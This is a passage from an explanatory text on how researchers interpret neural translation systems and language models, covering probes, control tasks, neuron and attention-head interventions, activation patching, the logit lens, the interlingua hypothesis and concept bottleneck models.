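The source share doesn't show what kind of information a decoder takes from the source sentence. To write "großer", a decoder could use the facts that "great" is an adjective and that it describes "teacher". Training doesn't explicitly require the encoder to record such facts. Researchers test whether it does so anyway by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict a known property from the network's activations. Others change or remove parts of the network and observe how the translation changes. Most of this work dates from 2016 to 2020 and concerns networks built only for translation.

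### How a probe works

In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight asked whether an English–French encoder records if a sentence is active ("I taught French") or passive ("I was taught French"). Their method has four steps:

1. Train the translation network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run labelled sentences through the encoder and save the activations. Shi and colleagues used 10,000 English sentences, and each gave a vector h of 1,000 numbers.
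3. Train a small classifier on most of the saved vectors, here 9,000. Theirs was a logistic regression, p(passive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))), which learns only the weights w and the constant b.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining vectors.

The probe was right for 92.8% of the test sentences. Other probes found a lot of other information about syntax, but not subtler details such as which word a phrase belongs to.

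Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017), in *Investigating ‘Aspect’ in NMT and SMT*, point out that English marks the passive explicitly, with a form of "be". The encoder may therefore have preserved the words without encoding anything else about the sentence. *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020) gives some support to this. It compared encoders for six target languages and found that they stored similar information about English syntax, drawn largely from explicit cues in the word forms.

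### Word forms in lower and higher layers

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) probed the encoder's vectors for single words. Given the vector for "großer" in a German sentence, one probe was trained to predict the part of speech (adjective) and another the full grammatical form, including features such as gender and case. The translation networks were recurrent with two layers, and each probe had one hidden layer. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for networks that translate into English.

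| | Word vectors | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, part of speech | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| French, part of speech | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Czech, part of speech | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| German, full form | 87.6 | 89.5 | 88.7 |

The word vectors in the first column come from before the encoder and contain no information about the rest of the sentence. Most of the score therefore depends only on the word itself, and the first layer's use of context removes about a quarter of the remaining errors for German parts of speech. The second layer does slightly worse than the first, but adding it improves the translations, by 1.1 BLEU points in an Arabic–Hebrew system. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that lower layers concentrate on word structure and higher ones on meaning, but they didn't probe for meaning, so that part is a guess. The differences are also small, and the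 tags treated as correct came from automatic taggers, which make mistakes.

The way the network represented words affected part-of-speech accuracy more than the choice of layer did. When the network built its Arabic word vectors from letters instead of treating each word as a unit, accuracy rose from 80% to 94%. The gain was largest for words that had not appeared in training, probably because Arabic expresses "the" and many plurals through prefixes and suffixes.

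The target language also had an effect. German vectors scored 93.5% when the network translated into English and 92.7% when it translated into Arabic, even though Arabic has far more endings and might be expected to make the encoder record more grammar. A word can be copied without identifying its part of speech, and a network that only learned to copy German scored 89.3%.

### Information that the decoder may not use

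A probe can score highly on information that the network doesn't use. Suppose an encoder's vector has two numbers, one for tense and one for topic, and the decoder multiplies the tense number by zero. A probe could read the tense perfectly, but removing it wouldn't change any translation.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues compared how accurately a probe could predict French verb tense from the encoder's vectors with how often the decoder's translations used the right tense. French has two common past tenses where English often has one. "I owned a car" becomes "Je possédais une voiture", in the imparfait, while "I owned a car for two years" becomes "J'ai possédé une voiture pendant deux ans", in the passé composé. The team took 40,000 short English sentences from film subtitles, labelled each with the tense in its human translation, and trained a logistic regression probe to predict the label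 from the encoder's vectors. The probe was right on 91% of 2,000 test sentences, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common tense. Only 79% of the network's own translations had the right tense, and the team concluded that the decoder loses some of the information.

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the probe had to choose between two tenses, whereas a translation could contain another tense, or a verb missing from the list used in the team's automatic check. Of the 419 translations counted as wrong, only 143 had one of the two tenses where the human translation had the other. Excluding the other 276, the network chose correctly 92% of the time, about as often as the probe. On sentences with more ambiguous verbs, the same calculation puts the network behind the probe in two tests and ahead in one. The Spanish results have a similar problem. The probe scored 87% and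 the translations 58%, but the network often used a third past tense that the team had not included.

A phrase-based system, which had no vector for the whole sentence, got the French tense right 78% of the time. Many verbs nearly always take the same tense, so a system can often get the tense right without the context the probe was meant to detect.

A low probe score can also mislead. When Belinkov and colleagues probed the vector in an English–German decoder, the probe identified the part of speech of the word the decoder had just read 94% of the time, but that of the next word only 54% of the time. Yet this vector goes straight to the output layer, which the network uses to choose the next word. The second score may be low partly because several different words could often follow.

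### Control tasks

The probe may also learn the answers by itself. If "Lehrer" occurs often in its training sentences, it can memorise that vectors for "Lehrer" go with the label "noun", just as it could memorise any other label. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, for example 17 for "Lehrer" and 4 for "Geschichte", and keep it the same in every sentence. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. The useful number is then

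selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large probe scores 94% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, while a simpler one scores 92% and 60%. The simpler probe's result is better evidence of what the network stores, because that probe is much worse at memorising.

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a recurrent language model. Probes on its first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were considerably more selective. The small differences between layers in translation encoders might also look different with a control task. Control tasks only partly solve the problem, because a highly selective probe can still detect information that the decoder ignores.

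### Better translations and worse scores

Cífka and Bojar (2018), in *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?*, found that the sentence vectors of better translation networks revealed less about meaning, which suggests that networks don't have to understand sentences to translate them. They trained networks to translate from English into Czech and German by compressing every sentence into a vector with a fixed number of values. They then used these vectors for ten classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another.

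In these tests, Czech networks that translated better tended to score lower on measures of meaning. The average correlation between these measures and BLEU was −0.57 for Czech, and the pattern was weaker for German. The Czech network with the lowest BLEU score, 5.4, averaged 73.0% on the ten tasks, while the one with the highest, 18.4, averaged 70.0%. Averaging ready-made word vectors, without any translation network, gave 75.8%.

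The best translators may have stored meaning in a form that these tests measured poorly. They used several attention heads to compress the sentence into a vector, and each head tended to cover a different stretch of the sentence. They would then store the teacher in different parts of the vector for "The teacher praised the pupil" and "The pupil was praised by the teacher", making the two vectors less similar even if both contain the same facts. Czech networks with more heads tended to translate better but score lower on meaning, so the design of the network may explain much of the correlation. The result is also compatible with the probes for word forms, because Cífka and Bojar tested meaning, not grammar.

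### Changing a translation by setting neurons

Interventions can show more directly than probes what the decoder uses. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, first looked for important neurons without using any grammatical labels. They reasoned that separately trained networks should learn the same important properties. They trained 18 recurrent networks on United Nations documents, three for each of five target languages and three that only copied English. One of their rankings gives each of the 500 neurons in an encoder's top layer its highest correlation with any neuron in another network:

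score(i) = max over j of |ρ(i, j)|

A neuron gets a high score if some neuron elsewhere rises and falls on the same words, or does exactly the opposite.

Setting the 50 top-ranked neurons of an English–Spanish network to zero lowered its BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while doing the same to the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. Another method ranked directions, which combine many neurons, and removing just five directions lowered the score by 15 points. The most important information was therefore spread over combinations of neurons, as in the earlier examples of superposition.

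Some single neurons still had a recognisable role. Many tracked the position of a word in the sentence. One neuron in an English–Arabic network had mostly positive activations for present-tense verbs such as "recalls" and negative ones for past-tense verbs such as "published", including the irregular "held". It also responded weakly to "videos", presumably because of the final "s". Networks that only copied English had no closely matching neuron.

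To control translations, Bau and colleagues chose neurons differently, using labels to find those that best predicted a property of the translated word. They encoded the sentence, replaced the neuron's activation at one word with a new value α, and let the decoder continue:

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average for the current property, μ₂ is its average for the desired one, and β sets the size of the change. Suppose a neuron averages 0.5 for the present tense and −0.3 for the past. Then β = −1 gives −0.3, its past-tense average, and β = −2 overshoots to −1.1.

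The table shows the best success rates for English to Spanish. A change succeeded if the Spanish word aligned with the altered English word had the desired property.

| Property changed | Neurons set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The best tense change lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. When Bau and colleagues tried to turn the present into the past, only 8% of the words stayed in the present, but 42% ended up with neither tense. The neuron clearly affects tense, but setting it often damages the verb instead of converting it. They suspect that number and gender are spread over more neurons. Control would be most useful for gender, since translation systems have tended to translate a Turkish sentence about a doctor of unstated gender as "he is a doctor".

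Some changes were also extreme. To get the present tense in one French and one Chinese example, the team set neurons to −20 and −50, although neurons in this type of network (an LSTM) normally stay between −1 and 1. This shows that the decoder can respond to the neuron, but it is weaker evidence of what the neuron does in ordinary translation. A smaller value also garbled a translation, turning "The interested parties" into "Gran útil" (roughly "great useful"), which is singular, as intended, but makes no sense.

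### Specialised attention heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied transformers, whose encoders had six layers with eight heads each, or 48 in all. Relevance propagation gave a few heads in each layer much higher scores than the rest, and many of these had a recognisable role:

- Positional heads gave their highest weight to the same neighbouring position, the previous or the next token, at least 90% of the time.
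- Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation. In an English–Russian model, the best head for objects pointed from the verb to its object 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always choosing the most common relative position. For adjectives pointing to their nouns, the figures were 82% and 72%, because a word like "great" usually stands right before its noun anyway.
- One head in the first layer pointed to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a fairly uncommon one.

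To find out whether the other heads mattered, the team multiplied each head's output by a gate g_i and continued training with a charge for every open gate:

loss = translation loss + λ Σ_i P(g_i ≠ 0)

A larger λ closes more gates. On news and similar texts, removing 38 of the English–Russian model's 48 encoder heads lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15 points. On subtitles, removing 44 of the 48 lowered it by 0.25 points. Training tended to remove the specialised heads last. When Voita and colleagues also put gates on the decoder's heads, training removed encoder heads first and kept more of the heads that connect the decoder to the source.

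The 38 removed heads may have contributed to translation before pruning. The encoder's weights kept changing during pruning, so the remaining heads could take over functions from the removed ones, and some positional heads did start to track grammatical relations. When Paul Michel and colleagues removed heads without retraining in 2019, they could remove only about 20% of a translation transformer's heads before quality fell noticeably. The extra heads also seem to help during training, because networks trained from random weights with the same reduced set of heads usually translated worse than the pruned ones, by up to half a BLEU point.

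### Later tests in language models

Several of these findings have counterparts in language models. Michel and colleagues could remove about 40% of the heads in BERT, a language model from 2018. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) reports that researchers consistently find heads specialised for linguistic relations, but it also cites newer experiments in which a head's effect depends on the context, so it is risky to assign a head one fixed job. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a possible reason why so many heads can be removed. In its simplified mathematical model, which is not a language model, roughly one head per hidden feature is enough.

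In 2019 Ian Tenney and colleagues probed BERT and found parts of speech in lower layers than information about meaning, such as which expressions refer to the same person. This fits the guess about translation encoders, although it has the same limits as other probing results. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons across five GPT-2 language models trained from different random starting weights, much as Bau and colleagues had compared translation networks. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons had close counterparts in the other models. The success rates for changing tense, number and gender come from small recurrent networks, and none of these later studies tested whether a few neurons control those properties in a language model's translations.

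## How large language models translate

Researchers have also intervened in language models, but mostly on attention heads and whole layers rather than single neurons. They couldn't start from an attention table like an encoder-decoder model's, because in most language models every head spreads its weights over the whole sequence, not just the source sentence.

*Salute the Classic* (2024) averaged the attention weights over all 32 layers of a language model fine-tuned for translation. When the model translated "Heute gehe ich in den Park.", the English tokens all tended to put their weight on the same German word, "in", so the averaged weights do not show which German and English words correspond.

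Even when an attention head's highest weight within the source falls on the right word, that weight can be very small. *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) presents a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. For each language pair, it reads the attention of eight heads in Google's Gemma 4 E4B, chosen because their highest weight within a sentence tends to fall on the right source word. On 78 test prompts, an average of 81% of the attention went to prompt positions outside the source, such as the instruction and the translation so far, and only 17% to source words. The system still works because it uses only the position of the highest weight within the source. At a delay of about two seconds, its English–German translations scored 28.8 BLEU, compared with 22.4 for the organisers' baseline.

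### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another and measures how the output changes. If a prompt lacks some piece of information, and copying in one attention head's activation from a complete prompt restores the correct output, that head carries the missing information.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, used this to separate two parts of the task, writing in the right language and preserving the meaning. Their clean prompt c consists of five sentences with their translations, followed by a sixth sentence without one. It contains no instruction, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. They compare it with two kinds of corrupted prompt c̃:

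- In a language corruption, the five translations are correct but in a mixture of other languages. The examples still show that the task is translation, but not that the answer should be in German.
- In a meaning corruption, the five answers are random German sentences. The examples show that the answer should be in German, but not that it should mean the same as the source.

The importance of head l is then

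Δ_l = log p(y | c̃, a_l(c̃) ← ā_l(c)) − log p(y | c̃)

where y is the correct next token, a_l(c̃) is the head's activation on the corrupted prompt, and ā_l(c) is its average activation over many clean prompts. The arrow means that the second replaces the first. Suppose that after a language corruption the model gives "Die" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of "Die Geschichte ist ein großer Lehrer". If patching one head raises this to 0.10, then Δ is log 0.10 − log 0.02 = 1.6. A head that has nothing to do with the language would leave the probability at 0.02 and get a score of zero.

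Earlier studies had mostly patched translations of single words, where the next token is the whole answer or most of it. A sentence has many tokens, so someone has to decide at which of them to measure the effect. Lasnier and colleagues give both prompts the correct translation up to each position i and pick the position where the two predictions differ most:

i* = argmax_i D_KL( P(· | c, y_<i) ‖ P(· | c̃, y_<i) )

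D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With a language corruption, the largest difference will often be at the first word, since the answer could begin with "Die", "L'histoire" or a Russian word. Once the answer begins with "Die Geschichte", the model is likely to continue in German even with the corrupted prompt. With a meaning corruption, the difference may be larger at "Geschichte", because "Die" is a common opening for German sentences whatever their meaning.

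In a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights, measuring at the first token gave the same top two language heads as the KL method. In smaller models, the results depended more on the token position.

### Heads for the language and heads for the meaning

Lasnier and colleagues tested 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back, on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Only five to ten heads stood out for each kind of corruption, fewer than 1% of the total by their count, and they were largely the same heads in every direction. The researchers call the heads that repair a language corruption "language heads" and those that repair a meaning corruption "translation heads".

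The two groups are mostly separate, but they overlap more than chance would predict. The team took the top 5% of heads on each list and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one, which gave 0.13. At that ratio, two lists of 50 heads would share 11 or 12, while two random lists of the same size would share only two or three.

To test whether the heads can cause translation, the researchers gave Gemma 3 12B a source sentence without instructions or examples. As the model wrote, they added the heads' average outputs from the clean prompts to the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Doing this with about 1% of the heads from each group made the model translate about as well as it did when told which languages to translate between. Using only one group gave much worse translations.

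When the model translated from English, removing 1% of its heads, all from the language group, made it mix several languages within a sentence. Removing translation heads degraded the output more gradually, producing poor translations and repetitions of the source. When the model translated into English, it still wrote in English whichever group was removed, but the quality collapsed without the translation heads. The team suggests that English is the default for a model trained mostly on English, and that language heads are needed to override it. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less damage.

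The heads' outputs also transfer between translation directions. The researchers combined the language vector for one direction with the translation vector from another and still got a good translation into the first direction's target language, except with Wolof, which these models write badly. When they converted the vectors into the nearest words in the vocabulary, the language vector for French gave "French", "Québec" and "France", and the one for Swahili gave "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The translation vectors gave a jumble in many scripts, including "Pérez" and "Pokémon". Lasnier and colleagues take this as a sign that the translation vectors don't belong to any one language. That fits the transfer results, but a vector with no clear relation to any word would also give a jumble.

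Each vector is an average over many sentences, so it can only convey something general like "write in German" or "give an equivalent of the source", not the meaning of "History is a great teacher." Other parts of the network still have to find "teacher" and turn it into "Lehrer".

### Other searches find other heads

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the translation of single words. Their prompts name the two languages and give a word such as "cloud". To corrupt a prompt, they replaced the target language's name with an irrelevant word such as "Nothing". They used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. An ordinary patch can affect everything after it, whereas path patching holds the other components at their original values so that the change reaches only a chosen receiver, here the output.

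In Llama-2-7B, fewer than 5% of the heads changed the score of the correct word by more than 1%. Most of these were in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. Some attended mainly to the source word, some to the language names and colons, and some to neighbouring tokens. Knocking out these heads sharply lowered accuracy, while knocking out random heads changed it by no more than 2%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained only the most important heads on translations. Training 64 of them raised the BLEU score for Chinese to English from 15.6 to 21.3, slightly more than training the whole network did (20.4). It also left the model's score on a general knowledge test unchanged, at 45.9%, while full training lowered it to 42.6%. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), the conference version of the paper, concludes from such gains that the components found with single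 words also matter for sentences.

The gains are weaker evidence for this than they look, because randomly chosen components with the same number of weights also helped. Random components raised the English-to-Chinese score from 17.0 to 26.4, and the chosen ones raised it to 30.7, so more than two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right heads. The choice mattered more from Chinese to English, where random components reached only 16.9.

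*Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes attention heads that are closer to the old word alignments. According to Fuxa and Macháček, who chose their eight heads in the same way, a head's score is the share of translated tokens for which its highest weight falls on the aligned source token. As with the alignment tests of older networks, a good score alone shows only that a head looks plausible. But when Liu and colleagues removed these heads, translation quality fell sharply, while removing other heads at random had little effect. Every model they studied had a small set of these heads, which was largely the same for different language pairs. During pretraining, the number of these heads rose quickly, levelled off and later fell.

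These searches identify different sets of heads. Lasnier and colleagues analysed Llama-2-7B to compare the heads they had identified with those Zhang and colleagues had identified for English-to-Chinese translation. Four of the earlier study's top five were language heads, which makes sense because removing the name of the target language mainly removes information about the language. But the head that Zhang and colleagues had ranked first had almost no effect in the new test. In a Qwen model, Lasnier and colleagues found no overlap between the heads they had identified and the token alignment heads.

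| Study | What the researchers compared | What the heads seem to carry |
|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues, language heads | Examples in one target language or in many | Which language to write |
| Lasnier and colleagues, translation heads | Matching or unrelated example answers | That the answer should mean the same as the source |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prompts with or without the target language's name | Mostly which language to write |
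| Liu and colleagues | Attention peak and aligned source word | Which source word to translate next |

A head that attends to "teacher" when the model is about to write "Lehrer" produces a different output for every sentence. Averaging its output over many prompts would blur the information it carries, which may be why the method of Lasnier and colleagues does not detect it. The percentage of heads said to "do translation" therefore depends on which part of translation the experiment removed.

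### Does the meaning pass through English?

None of these heads shows what form the meaning takes between the source and the translation. An interlingua is a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language. Builders of translation systems have long wanted one because translating directly between ten languages involves 90 directions, while an interlingua would require only ten translations into it and ten out of it.

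*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), by Melvin Johnson and colleagues, reported early signs that a network can learn something like this by itself. They trained a single encoder-decoder model on many language pairs, and it could then translate between languages that were never paired in training. They took plots of its activations as a sign of a form of interlingua, but the network may have shared meanings across languages only partly. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) added a layer designed to produce language-independent vectors, which clearly improved translation between pairs absent from training, such as French and Russian.

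Language models brought a different possibility, that the shared representation is simply English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this on Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vector h of an earlier layer j:

p(next token | layer j) = softmax(U h_j)

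where U is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token. The prompts asked for translations of single words, such as French "fleur" into Chinese "花". In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Then "flower" rose sharply, and only in the last few layers did "花" overtake it.

The model may have translated "fleur" into English and then into Chinese. But the logit lens can only output words, so it would also produce an English word if the model's concept of a flower were merely closer to "flower" than to "花". In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers, one for the concept and one for the language, and the output vectors are (1, 0.2) for "flower" and (0.6, −1) for "花". A middle layer with the vector (3, 0) contains the concept but nothing about the language. Its dot products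 with the output vectors give scores of 3 for "flower" and 1.8 for "花", so the lens gives "flower" 77% of the probability shared by the two words. If later layers change the vector to (3, −2), the scores become 2.6 and 3.8, and "花" gets 77% instead. The lens shows the English word in the middle layer even though the model in this example never represents that word. Wendler and colleagues prefer an explanation of this kind, in which the middle layers work in a concept space that is closer to English than to other languages.

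### Word order, language and concept

Patching can test this more directly. In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues copied vectors between word translation prompts and found that Llama-2 determines the output language in earlier layers than the concept. If the model first produced a complete English word and then translated it, we would expect it to determine the concept first.

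*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) adds word order to this test. In one example, Llama 3 8B is translating "I saw the green car" into French and has the beginning, "J'ai vu la". The next word should be "voiture", because French puts the noun before this adjective. A second prompt asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first and the next word is "rode". The researchers copied the vector of a single layer from the Dutch run into the French one. The result depended on the layer:

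| Layer copied from the Dutch run | Next word | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | voiture (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From layer 14 | verte (French, "green") | Word order |
| From layer 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From layer 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and concept |

At layer 14, the copied vector evidently encodes that an adjective comes next, but not yet which adjective or in which language. Later layers still get both from the French prompt through attention.

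In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of construction, word order changed first, then language, then concept. In the ninth, word order and language changed at the same layer. However, the separate effect of word order was small. On average, patching raised the probability of words like "verte" by at most 0.10, and by almost nothing in mGPT, the smallest model. The prompts were also short, artificial sentences.

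The logit lens results in the same study make it unlikely that the model forms a full English sentence in its middle layers. When Llama 3 translated a German phrase for "the red apple" into French, the middle layers favoured "apple". When it translated from French into German, they favoured "red". The English words therefore followed the target language's word order. mGPT, which was trained on a balanced mixture of languages, showed no English stage. That suggests the English words are a result of the training data and aren't necessary for translation, though mGPT has only 1.3 billion weights and may differ from Llama 3 in other ways.

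In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the features it used, which were of the kind that sparse autoencoders look for. Much the same features represented "small" and "opposite" in all three languages, and features specific to each language then led to the right word. English again had a special status, as something like the default output. *Separating Syntax from Language* cites this work as evidence of circuits shared between languages, but it is indirect evidence about translation because the task was finding opposites.

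Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the models they studied tended to answer factual questions by recalling the answer through an English-centred mechanism and then translating it into the language of the question. Some wrong answers came from the translation step. English may therefore matter more for recalling a fact than for translating a sentence.

### Three tests of the interlingua hypothesis

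*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann et al., 2026) proposes that language models translate by converting the source text into features shared across languages and generating the target text from those features, largely with the same mechanisms they use for text in a single language. The paper tests three predictions of this hypothesis.

If there is no special machinery for each language pair, the quality of a translation should depend on how well the model handles each language separately. The team modelled the BLEU score from source S to target T as

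BLEU_ST ≈ μ + α_S + β_T

where μ is the overall average, α_S is a bonus or penalty for the source language and β_T is one for the target. If the average is 25, German as a source adds 3 and Turkish as a target subtracts 8, the prediction is 20. This simple sum explained 93% of the variance for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for Aya-23-8B. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test in the two languages explained 74% and 51%, and an extra term for the combination of languages added almost nothing.

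Much of the 93% has little to do with an interlingua. For Llama, average scores varied 9.3 times as much between target languages as between source languages, so the target language alone accounts for roughly 84% of the variance. BLEU counts matching word sequences, so high scores are harder to achieve in languages with many word endings, whatever mechanism the system uses. Separate phrase-based systems, one for each language pair, might also show strong effects of this kind. The result would mean more if the researchers had compared it with results from such systems.

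The second prediction is that the same heads should matter for translation and for other tasks. Brinton and colleagues took a correct translation r and compared its probability after the right source sentence and after a different one:

M = log p(r | right source) − log p(r | wrong source)

They then estimated how much each head contributes to M. Patching every head separately would have taken too many runs, so they used the gradient:

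effect ≈ ∇_z M · (z_right − z_wrong)

where z is the head's activation. Across 56 directions between eight languages, the same heads kept appearing near the top, some of them in every direction. For each target language, the team removed the ten heads that favoured the correct translation most. BLEU fell about twice as much as when they removed random heads from the same layers. The models also became worse at telling right from wrong answers on the knowledge test, again more than with random heads.

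A head that is important for almost everything would pass this test, since a random head is usually less important for any task. The overlap is also limited. Removing the same heads had a smaller effect on a grammar test, and Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that the heads are not completely independent of the task.

To test the third prediction, the researchers trained the models further on Xhosa, a language the models handled poorly. One version learned from Xhosa sentences paired with English translations, and the other from unpaired text that was 80% Xhosa and the rest English, French and German. The table shows BLEU scores for translation into English.

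| | Before | Unpaired text | Paired text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Xhosa | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya-3B, from Xhosa | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from French | 43.27 | 42.28 | 38.87 |

Unpaired text gave Llama 99% of the improvement that paired text did, and gave TinyAya 73%. This is the most convincing of the three tests, because translation improved even though the unpaired text contained no examples of it. The set-up was favourable, though, since the models already wrote good English and mainly had to learn to read Xhosa. The last row also shows that training on the paired text lowered Llama's French score by more than four points, perhaps because the sentences were of lower quality or less varied. This damage may also have limited its Xhosa score, which would make unpaired text look better by comparison.

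The result concerns models that have finished pretraining. Their pretraining text probably contained many translations, and Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that these may be necessary for learning a shared space.

### Dedicated heads or reused machinery

Some experiments suggest that language models have parts used mainly for translation. Liu and colleagues found that removing token alignment heads harmed translation much more than it harmed some other multilingual tasks. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) studied function vectors, which combine the average outputs of a few heads and can make a model perform a task. Removing the translation vector made word translation worse in several languages but did not harm performance on general tasks. The models had only 2 to 3 billion weights.

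Other evidence suggests that the parts used in translation also have other uses. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a head that continues repeated text. When a token recurs, the head finds the earlier occurrence and copies what followed it, even in a sequence of random tokens. The same head also helps to translate. As the model writes "C'est le plus grand temple", the head attends to the English words whose translations should come next, jumping back and forth where the word order differs. If many alignment heads work like this, translation is partly a loose form of copying.

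Language heads may also matter outside translation. In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for important heads using Wikipedia text in one language at a time, without translation. Disabling the top 2% of heads for Chinese in Aya-23-8B raised its perplexity on Chinese, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 8.7 to 14.1, while disabling random heads raised it to 8.9. For almost every language, disabling its own heads did the most harm. A model needs to keep to one language whenever it writes, so the same heads could select German for a translation and for a letter. This team and Lasnier and colleagues both studied Llama-3.2-3B, so someone could compare their lists of heads directly.

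The two views are compatible if a few heads detect that the task is translation into German, while general mechanisms process the English and produce the German. This would explain why average head outputs are enough to start translation in a model that can already translate, and why a model that learns to read Xhosa translates it better without seeing translations. Brinton and colleagues expect a mixture of mechanisms, including some specific to translation.

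Researchers could distinguish between these views by finding the language, translation and alignment heads in the same model, removing each group separately, and testing the model on tasks that share only part of what translation requires. Paraphrasing a German sentence in German preserves the meaning without changing the language. Reading an English text and answering a question about it in German changes the language without reproducing a whole sentence. Copying a sentence requires finding the next word in the source but not changing it. If removing the translation heads damaged translation but not paraphrasing, those heads would be dedicated to translation. If it damaged both equally, they would help preserve meaning in general. The comparison group should be heads that matter as much for ordinary text, because removing almost any important heads would do more damage than removing random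 ones.

### Which models researchers can test

Most of these findings come from models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Researchers could test much larger models with downloadable weights, although patching every head would take a lot of compute. But outsiders can't patch leading commercial systems such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, because they can't access the activations. Zhang and colleagues list closed systems as a limit of their method. Lindsey and colleagues could examine Claude 3.5 Haiku because they worked for its developer. Strong recent models may also reason in writing before they translate, and Brinton and colleagues note that their findings may not apply to such models.

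The results are also averages over many prompts, sentences and often languages. A head with a large average effect may have no effect on a particular sentence, and a head that determines one word may have an average effect near zero. Knowing that a model has language heads doesn't explain why it wrote "großer" instead of "guter", or why it translated one Kazakh document into Russian and the next one correctly. To explain that, a researcher would have to patch the model on that document, using a corrupted version designed for that mistake.

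## Models that expose readable intermediate steps

Engineers can design a network so that some of its intermediate results have a defined meaning, instead of searching a finished network for parts with a recognisable function. These results may be lists of named properties, comparisons with stored examples, word alignments or written arguments. A person can read them, but still has to find out whether the final answer depends on them in the way it appears to.

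### Naming a bird by its properties

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of properties that people have named, called concepts, and then predicts the label from that list alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as f(g(x)), where g turns the photograph x into concept scores and f turns the scores into a label. To convert an ordinary network, they give one layer as many units as there are concepts and train on photographs with both kinds of annotation. The joint version minimises

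Σ_i [L_label(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ Σ_j L_concept(g_j(x_i), c_ij)]

where y_i is the label of photograph i, c_ij is 1 if the photograph has concept j and 0 if not, and λ sets how much the concepts count. In the sequential version, g learns the concepts first and f then learns from g's predictions. In the independent version, f learns from the true concepts.

Their main test uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. A simplified example with invented numbers needs only three. The photograph shows a red-winged blackbird, a black bird with a red patch on its wing, but the patch is in shadow. The model gives "black body" 0.95, "red on wing" 0.1 and "yellow eye" 0.3, and adds up weighted concepts for each species:

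red-winged blackbird = 1 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.75

Brewer's blackbird = 1 × 0.95 − 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.25

If these are the only two species, the model outputs "Brewer's blackbird" with a probability of 62%. Someone who knows neither species can still read the list, see the patch in the photograph and change 0.1 to 1. The scores become 4.35 and −1.45, which raises the probability of "red-winged blackbird" from 38% to over 99%. A heat map has no number that a person could correct in this way.

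During training, the same photograph would have a label loss of 0.97 and concept losses that add up to 2.71. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the joint bird model, so the total loss would be 0.97 + 0.01 × 2.71 ≈ 1.00. A λ this small leaves the network some freedom to change what the concept scores mean if that helps it predict the label.

The joint model misidentified the species in 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and about 24% for the other two versions. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, all three versions did slightly better than the ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. For birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts.

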